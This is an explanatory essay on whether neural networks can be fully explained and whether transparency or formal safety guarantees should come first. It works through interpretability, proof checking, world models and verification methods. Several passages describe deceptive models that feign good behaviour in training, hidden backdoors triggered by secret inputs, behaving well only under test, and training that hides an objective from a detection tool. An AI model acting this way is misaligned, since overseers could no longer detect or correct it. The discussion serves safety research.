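# Whether AI systems can be fully explained, and whether transparency should come before guarantees

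## What a full explanation, transparency and a guarantee are

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in wide use today, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Programmers write the procedure that sets the weights, but training on examples determines their values. Developers can therefore print out everything inside a network and still be unable to explain, in terms a person could follow, why it gives one answer and not another.

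Researchers, philosophers and regulators disagree about how much this matters and what to do about it. Some want transparency first, so that people can inspect a system and understand how it produces its behaviour. They expect firm safety assurances to come later and to depend on that understanding. Others want to pursue guarantees directly, meaning proofs, or bounds with stated assumptions, that a system's behaviour stays within a specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must not do). Still others would settle for good test results, and some doubt that anyone could fully explain a large network. People on all sides use these terms loosely, so much of the disagreement is about what the terms mean.

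### How a neural network works

A network small enough to write out takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and returns a third, y:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)  
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)  
y = h1 + h2

Engineers call h1 and h2 neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Here h1 has the weights 1 and −1, h2 has −1 and 1, and the output y adds h1 and h2, each with a weight of 1. Given 7 and 3, h1 is 4, h2 is 0 (its total is −4) and y is 4. Given 3 and 7, h1 is 0, h2 is 4 and y is again 4. Large networks stack many layers of such neurons, along with some other operations. In *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of methods for explaining AI, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) estimate that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million weights and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single image.

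Training finds the weights by correcting errors. Suppose the weight from h2 to the output started at 0.5. For the pair 3 and 7, the network would return 2, but the correct answer is 4. The training program calculates that raising this weight slightly would reduce the error, so it raises the weight a little. With squared error and a step size of 0.01, one correction to this weight alone takes it from 0.5 to 0.66 and the output from 2 to 2.64. Many more corrections bring the weight close to 1. The program receives only pairs of numbers and the correct answers, with no instruction to measure a distance.

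According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020), people wrote the rules in older AI and the computer applied them to data, so a reader of the code could in principle trace any output. In machine learning, people supply the data and the computer produces the rules.

The six weights are a complete record of the small network, but an explanation of it is a sentence like "It gives the distance between the two inputs". The weights don't contain that sentence, so a person has to find it and check it, which takes about a minute with six weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, described the same gap in large networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can compute any quantity inside it, but beyond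 pointing to the weights and operations, "we cannot say how it classifies an image as a cat or a dog". Researchers have since worked out parts of what such networks compute, but they are still far from a full explanation.

### Three demands on a full explanation

A full explanation has to be accurate, complete and understandable by a person. It is accurate if it contains nothing false about the system, and complete if it covers everything the system does. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), drawing on earlier work by Kulesza and colleagues, calls accuracy "soundness" and describes it as "nothing but the truth", and describes completeness as "the whole truth".

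Even for the distance network, an explanation can meet some of the demands and not others. "When x1 is larger, y is x1 minus x2" is accurate and easy to follow, but it leaves out half the cases. "y is the larger of the two inputs" covers every case and is even easier to follow, but it is false, though anyone who tried only pairs such as 7 and 0 would never notice. The list of weights is accurate and complete, but a reader can understand it only because it is so short, and nobody can understand a list of 50 million weights.

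Gilpin and colleagues accept that revealing every operation and parameter of a network gives a "perfectly complete" explanation of it. The difficulty, in their view, is making an explanation both readable and complete, and they count accuracy as part of completeness. They would therefore judge a method of explanation by how it performs across the whole range from most readable to most complete. They consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified explanation whose limits those people cannot see.

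Experiments in two modest settings suggest that incomplete explanations can mislead people, but that longer ones can be harder to use. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* cites a study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations that came with a recommendation system and found that completeness mattered for forming a correct picture of it. It also cites an experiment on predicting house prices, in which people found it harder to anticipate a model's output from longer explanations.

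Not every use of AI requires a full explanation, transparency and a guarantee. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) contrasts software that reads laser-printed text, which hardly needs a sound explanation if it is accurate, with models used in healthcare, which do need one.

### One output or the whole model

Someone refused a loan wants to know why, while a regulator may want to know how the system treats applicants in general. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the standard terms "local explanation" for an account of one output or a small group of them, and "global explanation" for an account of the whole model. In the strongest sense, a model is globally interpretable if one person can follow every step leading to every possible output. Mittelstadt considers that achievable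 in practice only for relatively simple models.

Local explanations are much easier to get than full ones, but they can mislead anyone who applies them to other inputs. A widely used method called LIME makes small changes to an input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Around the pair 7 and 3, such a method would find that y equals x1 minus x2, which is exactly right for inputs near that pair. At 3 and 7 the same formula wrongly gives −4, and the user can't tell from the local result where the formula stops holding.

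An explanation can also get every output right and still describe the wrong process. "The network finds the larger number and subtracts the smaller from it" predicts y for every pair. But the network computes both differences, replaces any negative one with zero and adds the results, without ever identifying the larger number. Changing the network reveals the discrepancy. If h2 is removed, the true account predicts that y will be 0 whenever x2 is larger, while the quoted explanation gives no reason to expect that. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what the system computes, and plausible if it convinces people.

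*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones. It gives the example of a second program that learns from human-written explanations to produce text justifying a model's decisions. The text may be convincing because the program learned from explanations people wrote, but nothing ties it to the model's own calculation. The same concern applies to chatbots that explain themselves. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and describes a doctor who accepts such an explanation without checking it and chooses the wrong treatment.

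A faithful explanation may well make a system look worse than a merely plausible one would. Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, mentions an image classifier that reliably tells wolves from huskies, apparently by the snow in the background. A plausible explanation about muzzles and ears would have hidden the flaw. Weller also describes an experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library copying machine. When they gave no reason, 60 per cent of people agreed. When they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93 per cent agreed, almost the same as with a real reason. Letting a stranger jump a queue is a much smaller matter than a medical decision, but the result gives some reason not to take a reader's satisfaction as evidence that an explanation is true.

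### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is a lack of transparency, whatever the cause. In a 2016 article on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes, which need different remedies: secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and the complexity of the system.

Secrecy is a matter of law and commerce. COMPAS, a program that several US states have used to score how likely prisoners are to reoffend, belongs to a company that treats its calculations as trade secrets, as Walmsley recounts. A court or a legislature could change that. Disclosure is what a company publishes about its own systems. It is easy to confuse with transparency, partly because writers use the words differently. Walmsley distinguishes "outward" transparency, about developers and their dealings with users, from "functional" transparency, about a system's inner workings. Mittelstadt reserves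 the word for information about how people design, test and govern a system. A company can disclose that information thoroughly while the system stays opaque. Publishing the distance network would be enough to explain it fully, but most of the work of explaining a large language model would remain after its weights were published.

The easiest cause of opacity to overlook is the reader's lack of training. The formulas above are opaque to someone who doesn't know the notation "max", and a short lesson fixes that. Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, concludes that transparency always depends on who is trying to understand. He points to a draft engineering standard that calls for different explanations for users, bystanders and experts.

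The remaining obstacle is complexity. Strictly, a black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Héder asks why anyone would use the term for a model when they can examine every detail of it, and answers that they still don't understand it. Requiring disclosure or teaching people technical skills does not make 50 million weights readable. Networks can be even harder to understand when they store more features (internal patterns that stand for something) than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition.

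The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the most cited definition of this condition in a paper on computer simulations, *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Research might remove opacity that is not essential, but essential opacity would remain for as long as human minds stay as they are.

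Whether a network is opaque depends on what counts as "relevant". If every one of ResNet's 10 billion operations is relevant, no human will ever know them all, and the network will always be opaque. If a modest number of higher-level facts is enough, such as "it gives the distance", the network might one day stop being opaque. Humphreys leaves this open because what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

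Later writers have adjusted the definition. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds that the person responsible for a decision must be able to survey the steps in time to make it. By that standard, a model that specialists could explain in a year is still opaque to a doctor who has ten minutes. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts following Humphreys attribute opacity to the person's limits, and argues that some opacity has other causes.

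### Grades of assurance

How sure people can be that a system will behave as intended is a separate question from whether they understand it, and the answer is a matter of degree.

Suppose a tester feeds the distance network 1,000 random pairs of numbers between 0 and 100 and finds no errors. Strictly, that result covers only those 1,000 pairs. Because the tester drew them at random, we can also say with 95 per cent confidence that the network errs on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of pairs drawn in the same way. A proof can cover every pair of numbers, and here it needs only two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h1 is x1 − x2, h2 is 0, and y is x1 − x2. If x2 is larger, y is x2 − x1 by the same steps. Engineers call this kind of proof about a system formal verification.

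Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper in favour of guarantees, set out a finer scale from 0 to 10. The lowest levels are ad hoc and standardised tests. The next are programs that search automatically for failures, first without and then with access to the system's internal states. The levels around the middle are searches that would cover every possible input if they ran for ever. Level 8 adds a figure for how much a finite search has covered, level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure (zero, where there is a full proof), and level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues count only these top three levels as strong guarantees.

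Their example of a simple statistical argument is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. They conclude that it "probably" fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a failure, and for 95 per cent confidence the limit rises to about three failures per million miles. Either failure rate also assumes that driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest they might, the estimate may no longer apply.

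Proofs rest on assumptions as well. The proof above assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round. It also shows only that the network meets its specification, which is that y equals the difference between two numbers. Given compass bearings of 350 and 10 degrees, the network returns 340, although the directions are only 20 degrees apart. The proof is still valid, but the specification is wrong for comparing directions.

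Specifications about the world are even harder. Proving that a system never injures anyone requires a mathematical model of how its outputs lead to injuries, and that model may be mistaken. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A proof based on the model then holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. A guarantee covers only a particular specification under particular assumptions, and somebody has to judge whether both fit the case at hand.

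Anyone who reads the distance network's formulas closely enough to see what they compute has nearly written the proof. This isn't true of large networks, and Dalrymple and colleagues hold that a system could carry a guarantee while remaining uninterpretable. This raises the questions of whether AI systems can be fully explained, with an account that is accurate, complete and understandable all at once, and whether people should seek transparency or guarantees first.

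## The case for seeking transparency before guarantees

The argument below for learning to inspect AI systems before trying to prove things about them combines points from several authors. No single writer makes the whole argument, and some of these authors would accept only part of it.

1. Transparency comes in degrees, and each degree helps. A guarantee that fails in one place may be worthless.
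2. Nobody can specify the right property of a system, or prove that the system has it, without understanding the system.
3. Inspection gives developers feedback during training, so they can correct errors they didn't foresee.
4. People should therefore pursue transparency first.

Transparency could come "before" guarantees in more than one sense. If guarantees depend on transparency, transparency has to be achieved first. If transparency is only easier to achieve, work on it will produce results sooner, but someone could still reach a guarantee without it. Some of the arguments show only that transparency is also useful, which is not a reason to put it before guarantees.

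### The common view in 2013

Luke Muehlhauser described an early version of the argument in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He presented it as "one common view", in which testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but people who can also look inside a system have more ways to check it.

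In *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, the forum thread that followed the post, one participant gave an example of a weakness that testing can miss but reading the code can reveal. Quicksort, a common method of sorting lists, usually takes roughly n log n steps to sort n items, but for a few rare lists it takes roughly n². For a million items, that is about 20 million steps versus a trillion. Someone who times the program on 1,000 random lists will probably see only fast results, while an attacker who reads the code can construct a slow list and use it to cripple the system. Another participant objected that no serious tester would use only random lists. That is fair, since the simplest version of quicksort is slow on a list that is already in order, and a good tester might well try one. Still, someone who reads the code can work out which lists are slow without guessing.

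Muehlhauser saw a conflict between transparency and performance. Neural networks and other methods that predicted well were hard to interpret. Logic-based systems, in which people write the rules, were easier to read and to verify formally, but fewer people used them. He mentioned early attempts to extract readable rules from neural networks so that researchers could formally analyze their safety. This is the transparency-first approach on a small scale. Its weakness is that proofs about the rules apply to the network only if the rules accurately represent it.

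He recommended investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque methods more transparent. He also left three questions open. The first is how transparency changes with scale. A logical system with 200 rules may be clearer than a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) with 200 nodes, but with 100,000 of each, the Bayesian network may be clearer because people can at least query it for the probability of something. The second is whether labels such as "logic-based" reliably predict transparency, since either kind of system can represent the same probabilistic model of the world. The third is how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it.

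If scale and tools matter more than the type of system, it makes sense to build better tools for neural networks instead of abandoning them. Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, took that course. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with him, reports that Olah thought researchers could turn a whole network into code that people can read, though it might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system. He also expected networks to become easier to interpret as they improved, because weak ones lack the capacity to form clear concepts. He thought this would last until about human level, after which the concepts might be clear but alien. Olah based this prediction partly on comparing image classifiers, so it was a guess about other kinds of AI. Even if he was right, people would start to find it harder to inspect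 the systems that most need a guarantee.

### Partial transparency and partial guarantees

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that understanding models is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes it easier to look inside them and diagnose their problems. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, applies the same idea to government purchasing. It predicts a "gradient of interpretability" among the systems on offer and recommends that federal agencies prefer the more interpretable ones for high-stakes uses.

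Partial guarantees seem less useful than partial transparency. A proof that the distance network is correct whenever x1 is larger doesn't cover the other half of its inputs. If one unprotected case is enough for an accident or an attack, a proof that covers nearly every case may not help much.

But engineers make good use of partial guarantees. Muehlhauser quotes a 1995 article by Bowen and Hinchey on CICS, a large software system often cited as a success for formal methods. Engineers had applied those methods to only about a tenth of it. A proof about a critical tenth remains valid even if the rest has mistakes, provided those mistakes can't interfere with that tenth.

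Partial transparency is less useful for some purposes than the first premise suggests. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes understanding part of a model from establishing something about all of it. A researcher can show that a particular neuron detects cats by studying only that neuron, but a researcher who understands only half of a model can't establish that no part of it is planning to deceive its users.

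According to Amodei, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model by 2025, but even a small model might contain a billion or more. If a dangerous feature were equally likely to be any one of a billion, there would be a 3 per cent chance that it was among the 30 million. Researchers don't search at random, so the true chance could be much higher. But finding nothing dangerous in so small a share of a model is weak evidence that the model contains nothing dangerous.

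The first premise holds for finding faults. Even a little transparency can help with that, and it is easier to attain than a guarantee. But an incomplete explanation has much the same weakness as an incomplete proof when it is used to rule faults out.

### Specifying and proving without understanding

The second premise makes two claims, one about writing the specification and one about proving that a system meets it. On the first, the AI safety researcher John Fox warned in 1993, as quoted by Muehlhauser, that the soundness of a formal technique "can only be as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate" the conditions and hazards that will arise in use. Fox added that every real system is open to some extent. Users make mistakes, hardware corrupts data, and other programs turn out to be incompatible.

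Fox's warning is a good reason to be careful with guarantees, but it supports transparency less than it might seem to, because most of what he wanted people to foresee lies outside the system. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the modern example of trying to prove that a program will never carry out a series of harmless-looking actions that happens to trigger a bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The specification would have to cover bugs that nobody has discovered yet, and even a full explanation of the program would not reveal them. Steve Omohundro, who favours proofs, replies that every branch of engineering uses simplified models to deal with a complicated world. He proposes a gatekeeper that checks a proof before an AI system's solution can affect anything. Checking a proof takes little computation, and the gatekeeper would not need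 to understand how the system found the solution.

Understanding a system matters more when the specification is about its reasoning. To prove that a model never considers whether it could get away with deceiving people, someone has to know what such a thought would look like inside the network. Participants in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, a discussion on an AI safety forum, disagreed about how much that knowledge would help. One expected that a team of experts could reliably produce proofs in a year or two once researchers had solved the conceptual problems, and counted strong interpretability as part of that solution.

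The participant's analogy was a program that sorts lists. Ten different items can come in 3,628,800 orders, but proving that the program works doesn't require testing them all. A list is in order if no item is larger than the next one, which takes only nine comparisons to check. A program that keeps swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order can't finish until all nine neighbouring pairs are right. It must finish eventually, because each swap reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs by one, and there can be at most 45 of them. As with the distance network, anyone who understands why the program works already has most of the proof. The participant hoped that researchers would build safe AI in the same way, so that its design guaranteed it would pass the check.

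The other participant thought this made proofs sound too much like tests. We can often tell from a conversation whether Bob manipulated Alice, but proving that Bob will never manipulate anyone is a different task. The participant also doubted that "deception" can be defined precisely enough for a proof. Some cases of deception are clear and others aren't, and a good inspection tool could catch the clear ones.

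The disagreement depends on whether anyone can define deception as exactly as a sorted list, in which no item is larger than the next one. If no one can, transparency could make tests much better without ever leading to a proof. The second premise, that guarantees require understanding, would still hold, but it would be a poor reason to expect guarantees once people have that understanding.

The order hardly matters on one version of this premise. The participant in the 2019 thread who expected easy proofs valued them mainly as evidence of understanding, reasoning that researchers who can't prove a system is safe probably don't understand it well enough to predict whether it is. Someone in the 2013 thread went further and suggested that being able to write valid proofs about a system is what makes it transparent. Some ordinary programming tools support both proof and human understanding.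 In many languages, a programmer declares that a function takes a number and returns a piece of text. The declaration lets a checking program prove that certain errors can't occur, and it also helps a human reader understand what the function is for.

This can't be true of every system, though. A computer can sometimes verify limits on a network's outputs by mechanical calculation, without showing anyone how the network works. Evidence from small networks also suggests that understanding helps with proofs but may not be essential. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, the host said one possible lesson was that understanding made proofs somewhat easier to find.

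So the second premise supports seeking transparency earlier, but only for guarantees about what happens inside a system. A guarantee about outputs alone may not require transparency.

### Correcting errors during training

Hubinger's main argument is that transparency lets people learn from mistakes. If they can't see how training changes a model's internal structure, he says, they have to get that structure right on the first try. He is very sceptical that humanity can get almost anything right the first time, because some problems are hard to predict. He therefore considers transparency the hardest condition for success to replace and the least likely to be met by default.

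Testing the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow on more photographs of the same kind would not have exposed the flaw, because it would have kept getting them right. A developer who could see that it relied on snow could add pictures of huskies in snow, retrain it and look inside again. Amodei compares this kind of repeated inspection to medicine, where a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working.

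*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an "auditing game" that Olah's team at OpenAI, where he worked in 2019, used to try to measure progress. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another tries to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Anthropic later ran a similar exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others looked for it. Amodei reports that more than one team succeeded and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging because it shows that the tools can help an investigation, but the teams knew there was a fault to find, so it remains unclear whether the tools would reveal one that nobody suspected.

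Feedback of this kind can also make the tool that provides it less reliable. Suppose, in Hubinger's example, that a tool detects that a model's objective involves gold coins, and the developers train the model until the tool stops detecting this. The training may have removed the objective or changed it into a form the tool can't detect, and the tool gives the same reading in both cases. Hubinger wrote in 2022 that there had been essentially no progress on tools that remain reliable when developers train on their results. Using a tool only for a final check is safer, but if developers discard every model that fails and keep trying until one passes, they may still select a model whose faults the tool can't detect.

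Hubinger divides future transparency research into eight levels. At the first three, researchers learn to understand parts of a finished model, then how training produced them, and then how to use transparency tools in training without making the tools unreliable. The next three levels repeat those tasks for the whole model, as long as it isn't deceptive, meaning that it doesn't behave well in training as a deliberate pretense. The last two levels cover deceptive models as well. Hubinger thinks level six would put making AI do what people intend solidly within reach, because developers could then keep a model from developing the prerequisites for deception. At level eight, he writes, developers would have "a guarantee" of getting whatever sort of model they could ask for. The levels therefore run from modest transparency to something close to a guarantee, although he expects real progress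 to be less orderly.

A developer with a sound proof of the right property would not need this feedback. But Fox's warning applies more strongly here than to the second premise. As in the compass example, a valid proof won't reveal that the specification is wrong, but inspection might, because it can show that a model has learned something nobody thought to forbid. This is a strong reason to seek transparency early, while developers can still change the model, though it doesn't show that every guarantee has to wait for transparency.

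### What putting transparency first would require

Another argument for transparency works by elimination. Someone about to launch a very powerful AI system could have three kinds of reason to expect the launch to go well. They might have checked the system's outputs, for example by reading a plan before anyone carries it out. They might rely on precedent, because the system has done many similar tasks safely. Or they might understand its thinking well enough to know how it arrived at its plan and that harming people played no part in it. This last approach is sometimes called cognitive interpretability.

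Checking the output looks unpromising if the plan is beyond human expertise. A reviewer who reads a long DNA sequence may have no way to tell whether it does only what the system claims. Many plans also include steps such as "run some experiments and decide what to do next", which require the reviewer to trust the system's judgement anyway. Precedent doesn't help if the most important task has no harmless version to practise on, or if the system can tell practice from the real thing. The remaining option is to understand how the system thinks, but the argument shows only that this is the best of the three. People who find the other two hopeless may find this one nearly as bad, since developers know little about how AI systems think. The argument is also about what would make anyone even 50 per cent confident, rather than about proof.

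Amodei is more hopeful that AI can be understood, but he worries that this may not happen in time. In 2025 he was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He calls this "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* again defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work on a computer as a person would.

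If both forecasts are right, reliable transparency will arrive between three and nine years after the systems that need it. Amodei wants more researchers to work on the problem. He also wants governments to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, giving democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to work on interpretability before going further. By his own figures, that lead would be too short to close the gap, but it might be enough to meet Anthropic's more limited goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He doesn't want laws that force companies to inspect their models yet, because it isn't clear what such laws should require. He would ask companies only to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability in testing.

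The FAS memo describes the same problem from a government's position. Officials may have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind while they wait. The memo calls for faster research, but also says that a strong safety strategy needs testing and measures to keep AI systems under control. That makes transparency one of several useful tools, with no particular reason to come first.

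Some critics don't think transparency should come first. One participant in the 2013 thread suspected that it had become a "lost purpose". The participant argued that the goal is safety, and that transparency is only a means to it that stops working once a system is complex enough. They suggested that it might be better to build systems in layers that each check their own work, or to choose tasks whose results are easy to verify. Someone replied that checking each layer requires access to the system's structure, which is a kind of transparency. The reply is right about layered systems, but it doesn't address the suggestion about easily verified results, because a person can check that a list is in order without knowing how a program sorted it.

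Another participant thought that reading a program could make reviewers worse at finding its faults. Reviewers learn from comments and names in the code what each part is supposed to do, so they may not test whether it does anything else. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, an article on Amodei's essay, reports a more recent objection that people don't need to fully understand a system to use or regulate it responsibly.

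Someone who accepts all three premises still has to decide what to do while guarantees are missing. People tend to conflate two claims: that building powerful AI without something close to a proof of safety would be irresponsible, and that doing so would almost certainly end in catastrophe. The participant in the 2019 thread who distinguished them was unsure about the first and rejected the second. A person who believes either claim can still put transparency first, but only as a stage of research that has to lead to guarantees before anyone runs a powerful system. Amodei's proposals are less strict. He considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, and he hopes that better tools will make it possible to set limits on their errors, but he doesn't make a proof of safety a condition of using them.

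## The case for guarantees that do not depend on understanding

Aircraft makers must show that a design is safe before it carries passengers, and builders of nuclear power plants and medical devices face similar rules. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI should also have to show that their systems are safe, and that testing alone can't show this. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a fault that only a secret input triggers, which testers would have almost no chance of finding. And a system that can distinguish a test from real use might behave well only during the test.

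A proof covers inputs nobody thought to try, whoever supplies them. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, because even a very intelligent system can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They and Dalrymple's group also think people could rely on such a proof without understanding the AI system, or even the proof.

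Dalrymple and colleagues don't think people can do without understanding altogether. They mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas the later rate was below 0.4 per cent per decade, and they attribute the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering. Understanding did lead to safety there, although engineers needed to understand how structures behave in general.

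### Checking a proof without following it

Each line of a formal proof must either be an accepted assumption or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. By one common rule, "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". A program that checks proofs only has to compare symbols, so it works the same way whether the proof is about prime numbers or power stations.

A proof checker can be very short, and people who trust it don't have to read the proofs it checks. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, a library of computer-checked mathematics. It takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

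Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If a proof takes 40 steps and each step offers two choices, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates. But if a halfway point is known, the search splits into two searches of 20 steps each, with only about 2.1 million candidates in total. Choosing a good halfway point usually takes some idea of why the claim is true. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to supply these ideas, much as good programmers have an informal reason for believing that each part of their code works. The AI that finds the proof could be opaque, unreliable or even hostile, since the checker would reject a faulty proof.

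### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the verifier establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

As a simple example, two carts face each other on a straight track. Once a second, the distance network from the first section takes their positions and returns the gap between them. If the gap is below 5 metres, both carts brake to a stop.

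- **Specification:** the carts never touch.
- **World model:** they start at least 5 metres apart, neither moves faster than 1 metre per second, and each rolls at most 1 metre after braking.
- **Verification:** after a reading of 5 metres or more, the gap can shrink by at most 2 metres before the next reading, so it is still at least 3. If the carts then brake, they roll at most 2 metres between them and stop at least 1 metre apart.

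The proof holds whether the drivers speed up, slow down or reverse, as long as they stay within the limit, so it doesn't depend on predicting what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating people this way in general, with a world model that allows for a range of behaviour and a verifier that checks all of it. This avoids the need for an accurate model of the human mind, but a cautiously wide range may rule out many useful actions.

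On a wet track, each cart might roll 2 metres after braking, and the carts could collide. The proof would still be valid, but it would rest on a wrong world model. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to read and audit the world model, even if the AI remains uninterpretable. They grade world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, while a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3.

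People therefore have to understand the system's surroundings instead of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be easier. In their example, the rules of chess are simpler than any strategy for playing well, so someone could check that every move is legal without knowing why a strong program chose it. They accept that this may not be true in every field. Understanding the surroundings does seem easier for carts on a track, but in medicine the surroundings include the human body, which may be as hard to understand as the AI.

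They also propose safeguards in case the model is wrong. A monitor could compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two differ. Developers could also approve a system for a limited period, which is easier to verify than indefinite use.

### Moving learned behaviour into code

Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that anyone will easily prove much about large neural networks, whose workings seem "far too messy" to them. They would use a network to learn a task, move what it has learned into ordinary code, prove that the code meets a specification, and run the code instead of the network.

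They argue that the great advantage of neural networks is in learning. A small change in a weight usually makes a small change in the error, so training can improve a network step by step. Changing one character of a program may break it completely, so good programs are much harder to find by gradual adjustment. This advantage no longer matters once training is over, and they expect ordinary code to run just as well.

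One way to get the code is to have the AI write down what it knows, as a physicist turns a feel for falling objects into an equation. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that this may require AI at about human level, which some researchers think would be too late for safety. They suggest instead having a second AI examine the trained network and extract its method, an automated form of mechanistic interpretability. From the distance network, it might produce one line of code that subtracts one input from the other and drops any minus sign.

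So one version of their plan does rely on understanding networks, although an AI would do most of the work. It avoids the weakness of early attempts to extract rules from networks, because the extracted code replaces the network. If the extraction missed something, the code might do its job badly, but the proof about the code would still hold. The method might not work for something as large as a language model. Nobody has yet turned one into ordinary code that performs as well.

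People would write the specification with help from AI, and AI would write the code and the proof. Software that comes with a proof of compliance is called proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 doctoral thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure hardware that runs only such code. In their example, a terrorist group wants to use AI to design a virus and spread it with drones. The design program, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so the plan would have to get past several independent checks.

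They also argue that provable safety is the only path to controlling AI smarter than humans. Computers have a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. But a proof can exist without anyone having found it, and it might be too long for any computer to write down. So the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe, and whether people can get the proofs they need depends largely on how much calculation those proofs require.

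### Verifying a network by calculation

Many researchers try to verify neural networks directly. Suppose both inputs to the distance network are between 0 and 1, and someone who has no idea what the network does wants to know how large y can get. The network is:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)  
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)  
y = h1 + h2

The simplest method is to bound each neuron separately. The difference x1 − x2 is between −1 and 1, so h1 is between 0 and 1. The same is true of h2, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because h1 and h2 can't both be 1 at once. If the specification required y to stay below 1.5, this method couldn't determine whether the network met it.

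A more exact method considers whether each neuron is on (its total is positive) or off (it returns zero):

| h1 | h2 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | impossible, since x1 would have to be both larger and smaller than x2 |
| on | off | y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1 |
| off | on | y = x2 − x1, which is at most 1 |
| off | off | y = 0 |

The true limit is therefore 1, which the network reaches with inputs of 1 and 0. Every step is mechanical and can be done without noticing that the network measures distance.

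Each extra neuron doubles the number of patterns. Two neurons have 4, but 100 neurons have 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion patterns a second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them all.

Verification tools avoid most of this work with better bounds. For any total z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, a straight line that touches it at both ends. Applying this to both neurons gives

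y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

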